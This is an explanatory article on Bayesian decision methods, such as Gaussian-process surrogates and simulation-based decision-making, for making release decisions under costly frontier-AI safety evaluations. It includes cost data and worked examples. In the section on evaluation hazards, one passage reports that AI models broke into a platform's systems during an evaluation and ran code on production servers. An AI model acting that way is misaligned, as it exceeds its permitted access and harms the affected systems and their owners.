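# Bayesian decision methods for costly safety evaluations of frontier AI models

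## Costly evaluations and the decisions they inform

A safety evaluation is a set of tests that a developer, or an outside group working with the developer, runs on an AI model to learn what harm it could do. The results inform a decision to release the model, release it with added safeguards, hold it back, or test further. The decision is hardest for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, because people have little experience of what they can do. In Bayesian decision theory, a body of statistics for such choices, the decision-maker assigns probabilities to whatever is unknown, revises them as data arrive, and takes the action with the best average consequences. Climate scientists and astrophysicists, among others, use a family of Bayesian methods for cases in which every piece of data comes from a slow and expensive computer run.

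Evaluators of frontier models similarly have days or weeks, and a fixed sum of money, to learn whether a model is safe to release. Their unit of work is the evaluation run, one execution of a test on a model. A run may be a single answer to an item (one question or task in a test set) or an agent task, in which the model works for minutes or hours with tools such as a browser or a command line. The simulation budget is the number of runs, or the money or time, available before someone has to decide.

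### What the runs cost

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on a platform where developers share models and datasets, gathered prices for a range of tests in April 2026. Some of them, in US dollars:

| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent on 50 software repairs | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent on a set of general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
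| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine tests, once each | about $40,000 |

The $40,000 paid for 21,730 agent runs. The wide ranges come from both the model and the scaffold, the software that supplies the model with prompts and tools. A higher price does not guarantee a higher score. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and solved 28.5% of the tasks, while another cost $1,686 and solved 57.6%. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do therefore has to choose which configurations to pay for.

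Most of these prices cover only one attempt at each task, which is weak evidence about an agent's performance. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed in all eight runs. Repeating everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of evaluating a single agent on PaperBench to more than $75,000. Shorter tests would reduce these costs, but the methods that shrink question sets a hundredfold achieve much smaller reductions on agent tasks.

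Newer figures are higher, though not directly comparable. In June 2026 The Decoder reported that running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 once through the Intelligence Index, a suite of capability tests compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, cost $9,940, compared with $4,970 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives an average of $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per task. The model produced 275 million output tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill), which cost $11,000 at $40 per million. The 28.3 billion input tokens would have added about $4,500 even if all of them had qualified for the 98% discount on repeated input.

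Multiplying the average price per task, $26.54, by the number of runs would badly overstate the bill. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests with one to five repeats of each task, 6,252 runs in all. Single-answer questions account for 4,000 of those runs, nearly two thirds, but only a quarter of the index's weight. The price also depends on the model's effort setting. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five levels of effort and found that the highest used 11 times as many output tokens as the lowest, while the index score rose from 58 to 66, so an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities would have trouble justifying the lowest setting.

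*EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software repair tasks, costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models, and that a development cycle can involve dozens of passes.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of AI performance falls fast, but that the cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen because the models at the top are larger and reason at greater length. In a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls anywhere from ninefold to 900-fold a year, and that thorough and timely evaluation costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. This is a concern for safety because an ability that is expensive to detect when it first appears may be cheap to use soon afterwards.

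All of these suites measure capability, and a high score in them is not evidence of harm. Tests of dangerous capability often also involve long runs and many tools, so their running costs are probably of the same order. They can also have additional costs. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that a harder version of one popular hacking test would require unpublished software vulnerabilities, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

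Hugging Face points out that even a $40,000 evaluation is negligible next to a training bill of $50 million to $100 million. For a university group or a small nonprofit, it may be the whole budget. A developer is more likely to run short of time than money.

### Time and access

An expensive evaluation can finish quickly if its runs happen in parallel. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build interactive simulated worlds from video, compared nine methods on 222 tasks. By the paper's estimate, the comparison took about $9,700 in model calls, 1,044 hours of agent time and 286 hours on graphics processors. The agents' runs would take 43 days one after another, but a team that could start them all at once would need little longer than the slowest run takes.

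Axios reported in July 2026 that outside evaluators often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and reach its usage cap before they can complete a large evaluation. Some told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only one week, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

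Evaluators with little time mostly lose the chance to respond to what they find. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can apply existing tests and basic prompting, which bring out the obvious weaknesses. They usually have no time to design a test, adapt an old one or repeat a failed run. Extra weeks may delay the release, however, and the model can change so much in the meantime that the results describe a version the developer never ships. Deeper access can make up for some of the missing time. If evaluators can see the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token, their estimates vary less from sample to sample, so they need fewer samples for the same precision.

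Outside evaluators' access has since widened, but unevenly. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but noted that they fell short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised. One of the four, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, has since said that OpenAI narrowed its four-month pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that the limits could leave Apollo without a definite finding.

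The timing of tests is also disputed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model, shortly before release, come too late for harms that arise inside the company, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. If that is right, some of the most important evidence for a release decision does not come from evaluation runs, so using runs more efficiently will not provide it.

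Running an evaluation can be hazardous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a model evaluation, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident that month. The models executed their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Choosing an action before the facts are known

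A traveller choosing when to leave home for a flight can illustrate the basic Bayesian vocabulary. Each time the traveller could leave is an *action*, and catching or missing the flight is the *outcome*. The *utility* of an outcome is a number for how much the traveller values it. Suppose catching the flight is worth 100 if the traveller leaves at 10:00, but only 80 if they leave at 9:00, because leaving earlier means a dull wait at the airport. Missing the flight is worth 0.

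The traffic depends on whether a lane of the motorway is closed, which the traveller does not know. The *prior* is the probability the traveller gives to a closure before seeing any data, say 20%. Suppose a traveller who leaves at 9:00 always makes the flight, while one who leaves at 10:00 makes it 95% of the time if the road is open and 40% of the time if a lane is closed. The *expected utility* of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is 80 for leaving at 9:00 and 100 × (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40) = 84 for leaving at 10:00, so the traveller should leave at 10:00.

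Then the radio reports a queue at the junction. Queues form there on 90% of mornings when a lane is closed and on 30% of mornings when the road is open. These figures are *likelihoods*, the probabilities of the observation under each possible state of the facts. Bayes' rule multiplies each state's prior by its likelihood and rescales the products to add up to one. This gives the *posterior*, the probability of each state after seeing the data. The posterior for a closed lane is 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43%. The expected utility of leaving at 10:00 drops to 71, so 9:00 is now the better choice. If the radio had reported a clear junction, the posterior for a closed lane would have been about 3%, and the traveller would still have left at 10:00.

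In general form, with *a* for the action, *x* for the data seen so far, *θ* for a possible state of the unknown facts and *y* for a possible outcome:

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) · p(θ) / p(x)

EU(a | x) = Σ_θ Σ_y u(a, y) · p(y | a, θ) · p(θ | x)

The upper line is Bayes' rule, with the prior p(θ), the likelihood p(x | θ) and the posterior p(θ | x). The lower line is the expected utility. It sums the utility u(a, y) of every outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome given the action and the facts, and by the posterior probability of those facts. Integrals replace the sums if the facts or outcomes are continuous. The best action is the one with the largest EU(a | x).

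For a release decision, the actions might be to release, delay or restrict the model, and *θ* would cover what the model can do and how people would use it. The formula stays the same, and the difficulty is finding numbers to put into it.

### When the numbers come from a slow program

Suppose the traveller also has to estimate the figures of 95% and 40%, using a *simulator*, a program that produces possible outcomes from assumed facts about the world and a chosen action. A traffic simulator might place thousands of cars on the motorway, have each driver brake and change lanes with some randomness, and record when the traveller reaches the airport.

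Such a program can simulate queues, but it cannot directly calculate the probability of the particular queue reported on the radio. That would require a sum over every combination of braking and lane changes that ends in the same queue, and there are far too many. Statisticians call the likelihood *intractable* when they can simulate data but cannot compute the probability of given data. One standard remedy is to simulate under many assumed facts and keep those that produce something close to the real observation. This works well with a fast program. Roberts, Dietze and Huggins (2026) review the field in *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* and say that standard algorithms need tens or hundreds of thousands of simulator runs. At an hour per run, 100,000 runs take more than eleven years.

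The solution is a *surrogate*, a statistical model that predicts the result of an expensive run using little compute. The user fits it to the few runs already made and uses it to predict the rest. Roberts and colleagues describe several quantities that a surrogate may predict, including the simulator's raw output and the likelihood. For the traveller, the most convenient quantity to predict is utility as a function of departure time.

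A *Gaussian process* is a surrogate that gives both a prediction and an uncertainty for every untried input. Formally, it treats the values of the unknown function at any finite set of inputs as jointly normal, and lets the correlation between two values depend on how close their inputs are. Say the traveller is considering 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00, and before any run guesses a utility of *m* = 60 for each, with a standard deviation of *s* = 15. The correlation *ρ* is 0.8 for times one hour apart and 0.41 for times two hours apart. A simulated departure at 9:00 then returns *v* = 80, as any repeat would. For the other times the Gaussian process gives

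prediction = m + ρ(v − m), standard deviation = s√(1 − ρ²)

The prediction for 10:00 is 76, with a standard deviation of 9, and the prediction for 11:00 is 68, with a standard deviation of 14. Predictions for inputs further from the completed run stay closer to the original guess and are more uncertain.

The method picks its next run using a score called an *acquisition function*. A common one adds twice the standard deviation to the prediction, giving 94 for 10:00 and 96 for 11:00, so the method simulates 11:00 next. Although 10:00 has the better prediction, much less is known about 11:00, and it could still turn out to be the best time. Another popular score, expected improvement, is the average amount by which a new result would beat the best one so far.

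*Bayesian optimisation* is the search for the best input of an expensive function with a surrogate and an acquisition function. After a few starting runs, it is a loop:

1. Fit the surrogate to all the runs made so far.
2. Choose the input with the highest acquisition score.
3. Run the expensive simulator at that input.
4. Refit the surrogate with the new result, and choose again unless the budget has run out.

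In the example, the simulated traveller leaves at 11:00 and misses the flight, for a utility of 0. One missed flight may be bad luck, so the refit has to allow for noise. If the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 40, the predicted utility falls from 68 to 61 for 11:00 and from 76 to 72 for 10:00. The scores are now 87 for 11:00 and 89 for 10:00, so the next run tests 10:00. When the budget runs out, the traveller leaves at the time with the highest predicted utility. The noisier the runs, the less each one changes the predictions, and the noise in agent tests suggests that this problem would be severe for evaluators.

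Bayesian optimisation is one kind of *active learning*, the practice of choosing which data to collect based on what is already known. Roberts and colleagues focus mainly on another kind, which aims for an accurate posterior rather than the best input. They explain that choosing runs carefully helps because the plausible values of the unknown quantities often occupy a small part of the possible range, which a few scattered runs may miss entirely. A surrogate can then be accurate on average but poor for the plausible values. They also warn that errors in the surrogate carry over into the posterior, which may be biased and overconfident as a result.

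### Fewer runs, and the same decision

The natural way for an evaluator to judge such a method is by the decision it leads to. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) tests methods this way on a related problem, choosing a software agent. It separates the evaluation budget, which limits what a buyer spends on comparing agents, from a cap on the cost of operating the selected agent. The evaluation budgets range from 1% to 25% of the cost of running every agent on every task, and each method must end with a recommendation. A release decision similarly involves both the cost of evaluation and the consequences of acting on the results, which for a dangerous model could be far greater than the cost of testing.

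Savings in money and time should be counted separately, because a method that waits for each result before choosing the next run can't run everything at once. At Artificial Analysis's average cost and time per task for Claude Fable 5.2, a 300-task test would cost about $8,000 and, with unlimited access, could finish in an hour or two. If 60 well-chosen runs were enough, they would cost about $1,600, but they would take 44 hours one at a time, or between four and five hours in batches of ten. If the developer allowed only five runs at once, the full test would take 44 hours and the 60 chosen runs, in batches of five, would take about nine. The same method can therefore take longer than the full test for a developer with ample computing power but save time for an outside evaluator limited to a few runs at once.

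When an evaluator must choose among fixed actions by a deadline, we can compare the choice with the one that the full set of runs would have led to. We ask whether fewer or better-chosen runs can lead to the same release decision, or to one with a higher expected utility, and whether that saves money, calendar time or both.

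## Learning the expected utility of actions from simulations

Someone who only has to choose an action may not need an accurate posterior. In *Optimal simulation-based Bayesian decisions*, Alsing, Edwards and Wandelt (2023) apply this idea to problems where the likelihood is intractable and each simulation takes a lot of computation. Their method, simulation-based decision-making, fits a surrogate directly to the expected utility of the possible actions. According to the abstract, it is 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than standard methods. They tested it on two problems, a retailer's stock order and a deer cull.

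### Skipping the posterior

With integrals in place of sums, the expected utility of an action is

EU(a | x) = ∫∫ u(a, y) · p(y | a, θ, x) · p(θ | x) dθ dy

The symbols have the same meaning as before, except that the outcome may now also depend directly on the data, since next year's deer population depends on this year's. After substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior, we can drop the divisor p(x), which is the same for every action. The best action is then

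a* = argmax_a ∫∫ u(a, y) · p(y | a, θ, x) · p(x | θ) · p(θ) dθ dy

where "argmax" picks out the action with the largest value.

The usual solution has three stages. *Inference* produces the posterior. *Integration* computes the expected utility of one action, and *optimisation* repeats that calculation for other actions until it finds the best. For the integration, statisticians normally use the Monte Carlo method, which replaces an integral with an average over random draws. They draw N sets of facts from the posterior, simulate an outcome for each, and average the utilities:

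EU(a | x) ≈ (1/N) · Σ_i u(a, y_i)

*Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty* (2026) describes choosing an action as a simple post-processing step once the posterior draws exist. This is true if a formula gives the utility of each draw. But if each outcome requires an hour-long simulation, 100 draws for each of 100 actions take more than a year.

Alsing and colleagues leave out the separate inference and integration. They generate training data in four steps:

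1. Draw a set of facts θ from the prior.
2. Simulate the data x that someone would observe if those facts were true.
3. Draw an action a from the range of possible actions.
4. Simulate the outcome y of that action and compute its utility u.

They then fit a surrogate û(a, x), which predicts the utility from the action and the data alone, by minimising the total squared error:

Σ_i [û(a_i, x_i) − u_i]²

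The facts θ do not appear in this expression, and the traveller's problem shows why the method does not need them. Take 1,000 simulated mornings on which the traveller leaves at 10:00. A lane is closed on 200 of them, and the radio reports a queue on 180 of those. The road is open on the other 800, and the radio reports a queue on 240 of those. The traveller catches the flight on 40% of the 180 and 95% of the 240, which is 300 of the 420 mornings with a reported queue. The average utility on those 420 mornings is therefore 100 × 300/420, or about 71, the same figure that Bayes' rule gave. The calculation does not require the posterior probability of a closed lane, which is 43%, because closures already make up 43% of the simulated mornings with a reported queue.

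Minimising squared error finds this average. For one action and one set of data, the expected squared error of a guess *c* is

E[(u − c)²] = Var(u) + (E[u] − c)²

The variance does not depend on the guess *c*, so the expected squared error is smallest when *c* equals the expected utility. On mornings with a queue, this error is about 2,040 for a guess of 71 and about 2,860 for a guess of 100, even though 100 is the most common result. Absolute error would not work here, because it is smallest at the median, which is 100.

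Gorecki, Macke and Deistler (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Decision Making for Simulation-Based Models*, who developed a similar method at about the same time, prove the general case. They work with costs, which are utilities with the sign reversed. Let *m* be the true expected cost for given data and a given action, and *g* any other function of the two. Then

E[(cost − g)²] = E[(cost − m)²] + E[(m − g)²]

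The cross term vanishes because the average cost for any given data and action is *m*. A function can therefore reach the minimum only if it equals *m* for the data and actions that the training set covers.

The proof holds for a sufficiently flexible surrogate and unlimited simulations. After 50 runs, hardly any of the simulated data will resemble the real data, and the surrogate has to fill the gaps by assuming that similar actions and similar data lead to similar utilities. Alsing and colleagues mostly rely on a Gaussian process for this. Its input is now the action and the data together, and after several noisy runs it gives

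prediction = m + kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(u − m)

variance = k₀ − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here *m* is again the guess before any run, and *u* lists the utilities so far. *K* holds the covariances between the completed runs, and *k* holds those between the new input and each completed run. The variance at the new input before any run is *k₀*, *σ²* is the variance of the noise in a single run, and *I* is the identity matrix. With a single run and no noise, these formulas reduce to the ones the traveller used. The covariance falls with distance at a separate rate for each dimension of the action and the data. The method estimates those rates from the runs, which is hard to do well with only a few dozen.

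### When a few bad outcomes dominate

Fitting a surrogate by squared error can work poorly when an action occasionally goes very badly. Suppose an action has a loss of 10,000 with probability 0.001 and a loss of 1 otherwise, so its expected loss is about 11. A batch of 100 simulations has a 90% chance of containing no disaster and averaging a loss of 1. A single disaster raises the average to about 101. That run's squared error is also larger than all the others combined, which raises the predicted loss even for neighbouring actions that may be safe. Alsing and colleagues warn that the surrogate can become biased or unstable in such cases, particularly with limited training data.

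Their alternative is to learn the whole distribution of utility for each action and set of data, and then take its mean. A neural network outputs a probability density p̂(u | a, x), for instance as a weighted sum of several bell curves, and training minimises

−Σ_i ln p̂(u_i | a_i, x_i)

This network can learn that one action has a narrow range of results and another a long tail of losses. If the density has a suitably heavy tail, the training error from an extreme loss grows roughly with the logarithm of the loss instead of its square. The task also stays fairly small, because utility is a single number however many unknowns the simulator has, while a posterior has one dimension for each unknown. Alsing and colleagues add that the fitted distribution can be quite rough, as long as the expected utility peaks in the right place.

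Polson, Ruggeri and Sokolov (2024), in *Generative Bayesian Computation for Maximum Expected Utility*, learn the distribution through its quantiles. If q(τ) is the utility that an action falls below with probability τ, its expected utility is the average quantile:

EU = ∫₀¹ q(τ) dτ

Alsing and colleagues make a similar argument about tails: plain averaging over posterior draws is inefficient when improbable cases contribute much of the expected utility. However, they assume that simulations require few resources and that the user can run as many as necessary, which is the opposite of the evaluator's situation. They trace the use of curve fitting as a surrogate for expected utility, to find the best action, back to Müller and Parmigiani in 1995. Their own contribution in 2023 was to apply this idea to problems with intractable likelihoods and to choose the simulation runs carefully.

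Fitting a distribution still requires a guess about the frequency of disasters that no simulation has produced, and that guess can greatly change the estimated expected loss. For example, if the logarithm of the loss is normal with standard deviation *s*, the expected loss is exp(s²/2) times the median loss, or 1.6 times the median for *s* = 1 and 7.4 times for *s* = 2. A few dozen ordinary results can leave *s* quite uncertain.

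### Choosing what to simulate

Drawing facts from the prior and actions from their full range produces a surrogate that works for any data. A decision-maker with one set of real data, x*, and one decision to make has no use for most of this. Alsing and colleagues therefore adapt both draws as the runs come in. A *proposal* is the distribution from which the algorithm draws its next inputs. In the first round, the proposal for the facts is the prior, and the proposal for the actions covers their full range. Each round of their algorithm then works as follows:

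1. Draw a batch of facts from their proposal, and simulate data for each.
2. Train a neural network on all the pairs of facts and data so far, so that it approximates the posterior for any data.
3. Feed the real data x* into the network. The new proposal for the facts is an equal mixture of the prior and the posteriors from every round so far.
4. Draw a batch of actions from their proposal, and simulate the outcome and utility of each.
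5. Refit the surrogate for expected utility to all the runs.
6. Compute how probable each action is to be the best one according to the surrogate, and use this distribution as the new proposal for actions.

The rounds continue until the best action settles down.

The algorithm does approximate a posterior after all, but only to direct the simulations to facts that could plausibly have produced the real data. Those simulations no longer follow the prior, and without a correction the surrogate would give the wrong answer. Alsing and colleagues multiply each run's squared error by a weight, the prior probability of its facts divided by their probability under the proposals used so far. (In the Gaussian process, they divide the run's noise variance by this weight.)

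In the traveller's example, suppose the proposal closes a lane on half of the simulated mornings instead of 20%. Of 1,000 mornings, 450 would have a closure and a queue, and 150 an open road and a queue. The unweighted counts therefore give a 75% probability of a closure when there is a queue. Weighting closures by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and open roads by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 changes the counts to 180 and 240, which gives 43% again. An inaccurate posterior network therefore wastes runs but does not by itself bias the result. Because the prior keeps an equal share of the mixture, no weight can exceed the number of distributions in it, which prevents one strange run from dominating the fit.

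Alsing and colleagues' algorithm chooses actions by a form of Thompson sampling. *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (Kobiela and Gutmann, 2026) describes the general procedure, which samples one plausible version of the unknown quantities from the current posterior and takes the action that would be best if that version were true. In Alsing and colleagues' algorithm, the unknown quantity is the curve that relates actions to expected utility. An action with low predicted utility but large uncertainty is the best one on some sampled curves, so the algorithm still tries it occasionally. Because the draws are random, the algorithm can also choose a batch of different actions and run them in parallel.

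Neither of the two adaptive choices accounts for what a particular run would add. *Optimizing Likelihoods via Mutual Information* (2025) points out that drawing facts from an interim posterior may still use part of the budget on redundant simulations. Kobiela and Gutmann note that Thompson sampling eventually concentrates on the action that looks best, and may need many more runs to rule out its competitors. Concentrating on that action makes sense when every trial has real consequences, as when a website tests advertisements on real customers. A simulated deer cull has no effect on real deer, so there is no reason to favour good actions during the search, and scoring each run by its value to the final decision might work better.

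### Ordering stock

In the first example, a retailer knows the demand for a product in each of the past 12 months and has to order stock for the next one. Each item costs 90, including storage, and sells for 100. If customers want more than the retailer has, each missing item incurs a penalty of 100. With an order of *a* items and a demand of *y*, the utility is

u(a, y) = 100 · min(a, y) − 90 · a − 100 · max(0, y − a)

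Monthly demand is normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation that the retailer does not know. Alsing and colleagues generated the 12 months of data using a mean of 234 and a standard deviation of 5. The retailer's prior for the mean is normal, centred on 230 with a standard deviation of 10, and its prior for the standard deviation of demand is uniform from 1 to 10. The retailer can order from 200 to 300 units.

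This problem has a simple solution if the distribution of demand is known. One more item gains 110 if a customer wants it, a profit of 10 plus an avoided penalty of 100. If nobody wants it, the retailer loses 90. The retailer should keep adding items until the two balance:

110 · P(y > a) = 90 · P(y ≤ a)

The probability that demand does not exceed the order must then be 110/200, so the best order is the 55th percentile of demand. For a normal distribution with mean 234 and standard deviation 5, this is 234 + 0.126 × 5, or about 234.6 items.

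Alsing and colleagues ran their algorithm in batches of eight and counted the runs until the order came within 1% of the best one, which is 2.3 items in either direction. An order that far off reduces the expected profit by about 2%, from roughly 1,944 to 1,900, so the criterion is reasonable. But it is also easy to meet. A retailer who ordered the average demand of the past 12 months would probably meet it without running any simulations.

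### Culling deer

The second problem is harder. The mayor of a small island has weekly counts of deer and wolves for the past 20 months. Deer numbers are rising, and above a threshold of 120 the animals begin to eat the farmers' crops. The mayor must decide how many hunters to employ, up to 20, and for how long, up to eight months. The simulator is the Lotka–Volterra model, a standard pair of equations for the cycles of predators and prey, with hunters as an additional cause of death among the deer. Four of its rates are unknown. The utility over the next 12 months is

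u(a, y) = −a₁ − 50 · ∫₀¹² y(t) · [y(t) > 120] dt

where a₁ is the number of hunters and y(t) is the deer population at time *t*. The bracket equals 1 while the population is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. This formula does not quite match the story that Alsing and colleagues tell. In the story, the mayor pays for each day of hunting and each excess deer, but the formula leaves out the length of the cull and counts every deer while the population is too high. This does not affect the comparison of methods, which all solve the same problem, but the resulting plan is no guide to a real cull.

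Populations in this model can grow exponentially, so the losses have a heavy tail. To handle this, Alsing and colleagues used a surrogate that models the expected value of 1 − u as a log-normal process, which is essentially a Gaussian process for the logarithm of that value. Neither of their examples therefore tests the neural network that learns the whole distribution of utility.

They also reduced the weekly counts to nine summary statistics, such as the mean and variance of each population, and trained another neural network to reduce these to four, one for each unknown rate. The algorithm then ran in batches of 128, and the criterion was that the plan be within 10% of the best one.

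### Where the saving comes from

Alsing and colleagues report these numbers of runs for the two problems:

| Method | Stock order | Deer cull |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior only, without a decision | about 100 | about 2,000 |
| Monte Carlo | 17,000 | 190,000 |
| Surrogate without active learning | 80 | 4,096 |
| Surrogate with active learning | 48 | 1,024 |

The full method needed about 350 times fewer runs than Monte Carlo for the stock order and 190 times fewer for the deer cull, both within the advertised range of 100 to 1,000. The stock order settled after about 56 runs according to the paper's text but 48 according to its table, a difference of one batch of eight. If 56 is correct, the method needed about 300 times fewer runs.

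Active learning accounts for a small part of this reduction. Compared with fitting the same surrogate to runs from the prior, it reduced the number of runs by a factor of 1.7 for the stock order and 4 for the deer cull. The rest, factors of about 210 and 46, comes from using a surrogate instead of Monte Carlo averages. Active learning also split the deer cull's 1,024 runs into eight successive batches. The 4,096 runs needed without it could have been done at the same time, so with enough computers they could have finished sooner.

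The larger factor depends on how wasteful the Monte Carlo method is. Alsing and colleagues' baseline averaged 100 new simulated outcomes for each order, so 17,000 runs are enough for about 170 orders. But because demand does not depend on the order, the retailer could simulate 100 months of demand once, use the formula to calculate the profit of every possible order in each of those months, and choose the order with the highest average. That order is the 55th percentile of the 100 simulated demands, with a standard error of about 0.6 items, well within the tolerance of 2.3. With about 100 more runs for the posterior, this takes about 200 runs instead of 17,000, and the saving drops from a factor of 350 to about four. In fact, the posterior requires no simulator, because the likelihood of normally distributed demand has a simple formula. The example confirms that the method finds the right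 answer, but it is weak evidence of how many simulations the method saves.

Test results for an AI model are often like demand in this respect. One set of results can inform the decision whether to release, restrict or delay the model, so an evaluator who reuses them already gets most of this saving.

The deer cull is better evidence, because hunting changes the future population and every plan needs its own simulations. But the baseline simulated 1,000 outcomes for each of about 190 plans, including those that a few runs would have shown to be bad. A stronger competitor would first find the posterior and then use Bayesian optimisation to choose which plans to simulate. Alsing and colleagues do not report such a comparison. The competitor would need at least the 2,000 runs for the posterior, about twice the total for their method. If it needed another 2,000 to find the best plan, their method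 would use about a quarter as many runs. The surrogate without active learning needed 4,096 runs, more than the posterior alone, so in this problem the advantage over posterior inference depends on choosing the runs well.

The totals may also omit the simulations used to train the network that compresses the deer data. The paper doesn't report how many there were. If there were 5,000 and every row of the table omits them, the method would use about 32 times fewer simulations than Monte Carlo, instead of 190 times fewer.

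Both results come from a single set of simulated data, so they do not show how much the number of runs varies. Alsing and colleagues also knew the best action in advance, so they could see when the algorithm had found it. A real user would have to rely on the surrogate's uncertainty. After 1,024 runs of the deer cull, the recommended plan had stopped changing, but the uncertainty was still considerable, and a cautious mayor would have kept simulating. The surrogate does, however, show the expected utility of every plan as well as the best one. The mayor could see that the length of the cull mattered less than the number of hunters, and could choose among several almost equally good plans for reasons that the utility leaves out.

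Some simulators are too slow to run even 1,024 times. *Bayesian Inference of Expensive Simulators* (Soldát and Šmidl, 2026) considers simulators that take hours or weeks per run and allow only 10 to 100 runs in total. According to its survey, the best surrogate methods for intractable likelihoods need 1,000 to 100,000 runs even on simple benchmarks. The paper concludes that inference with intractable likelihoods is not feasible for very slow simulators, and focuses on deterministic simulators, for which the user can compute the likelihood directly from the output.

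Soldát and Šmidl's experiments also showed that the choice of which quantity the surrogate predicts often matters most. The common choice, the logarithm of the likelihood, did poorly because it reduces the simulator's output to a single number and discards useful information. Utility is also a single number, so Alsing and colleagues' surrogate may have the same problem, although Soldát and Šmidl did not test this. In the stock problem, it is easier to predict demand and calculate the profit from it than to learn the profit for every combination of data and order.

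### One network for any data

Gorecki and colleagues train a neural network to predict the expected loss of any action given any data. They draw parameter values from the prior, simulate data from them, and fit the network to the resulting losses by least squares. The method is *amortised*, meaning that the simulation and training happen once, in advance. When new data arrive, the network estimates the expected loss of each action in milliseconds, without further simulations. Alsing and colleagues' adaptive algorithm instead focuses on one dataset and would need new simulations for the next. An amortised network is therefore more attractive when the same kind of decision recurs.

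Gorecki and colleagues study problems where a formula gives the cost of an action from the true state of the world, so they don't need to simulate the action's outcome and can reuse each simulation with many actions. On every pass through the training data, they pair each simulation with a newly drawn action and calculate the cost. Their results were worse when each simulation kept the same action throughout training.

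Kobiela and Gutmann do even more of the work before any data arrive. They train one network to give the best action for any assumed facts, and others to sample plausible facts, or plausible best actions, given the data. They developed the method for two design problems in synthetic biology, both with intractable likelihoods. The goal is to have the next experiment ready as soon as the last one ends, which is useful when laboratory time is expensive and the simulator is fast enough to run many times in advance.

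Gorecki and colleagues compared their network with a stronger version of the usual approach than Alsing and colleagues used. In this version, a neural network approximates the posterior, and the method averages each action's loss over the same 1,000 draws from that approximation. Gorecki and colleagues trained both approaches on the same 500 to 100,000 simulations and measured how much worse the chosen actions were than the best ones, averaged over ten data sets.

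On a toy problem with one unknown, both approaches were close to the best possible after about 1,000 runs. On a linear problem with ten unknowns and a normal posterior, the posterior approach was slightly better. The direct network did better on the more complicated simulators. In a model of an epidemic, the posterior approach often needed ten times as many simulations to choose equally good actions. The direct network also did better at every simulation budget on a version of the predator–prey model, with four different cost functions. The posterior approach did worse because its posterior was inaccurate, not because it used too few draws, since using 10 or 100 draws instead of 1,000 made little difference. The tenfold reduction in simulations is more informative than the 350-fold reduction relative to a method that repeats its simulations for every action, but the tenfold reduction appeared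 only where the posterior was hard to learn.

Gorecki and colleagues' most realistic test used the Bayesian Virtual Epileptic Patient, a simulator of how seizures spread through the brain. The test covered a single brain region, with four unknown parameters and recordings reduced to ten summary statistics. Tissue excitability, one of the parameters, determines the right decision: leave a healthy region alone, do more tests on a region that a seizure might spread to, or intervene, for example with surgery, in a region that starts seizures by itself. The loss is zero for the right decision and the same for every wrong one.

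Both approaches reached a low average cost after a few thousand simulations, and the direct network performed about as well as the other approach. Both made their most costly decisions when the region was of the intermediate type. The choice between three fixed actions resembles a release decision more closely than the stock order or the deer cull does. A few thousand runs would be feasible for short tests, but not for agent tasks that take hours.

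Gorecki and colleagues deliberately assigned the same loss to both mistakes to avoid controversial assumptions, but this makes the problem easier than a real medical decision. With equal losses, the best action is the one that fits the most probable state of the region. Suppose a region has an 80% probability of being healthy and a 20% probability of starting seizures. If both mistakes have a loss of 1, leaving the region alone has an expected loss of 0.2 and surgery has one of 0.8. If missing the source of the seizures has a loss of 10 instead, leaving the region alone has an expected loss of 2, and surgery becomes the better choice. The decision then depends on how accurately the method estimates the probability of the less likely state.

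People who disagree about the costs may prefer the posterior approach, because each person can apply their own costs to the same posterior. The direct network needs retraining for every new cost function, though it can reuse the old simulations if a formula gives the costs.

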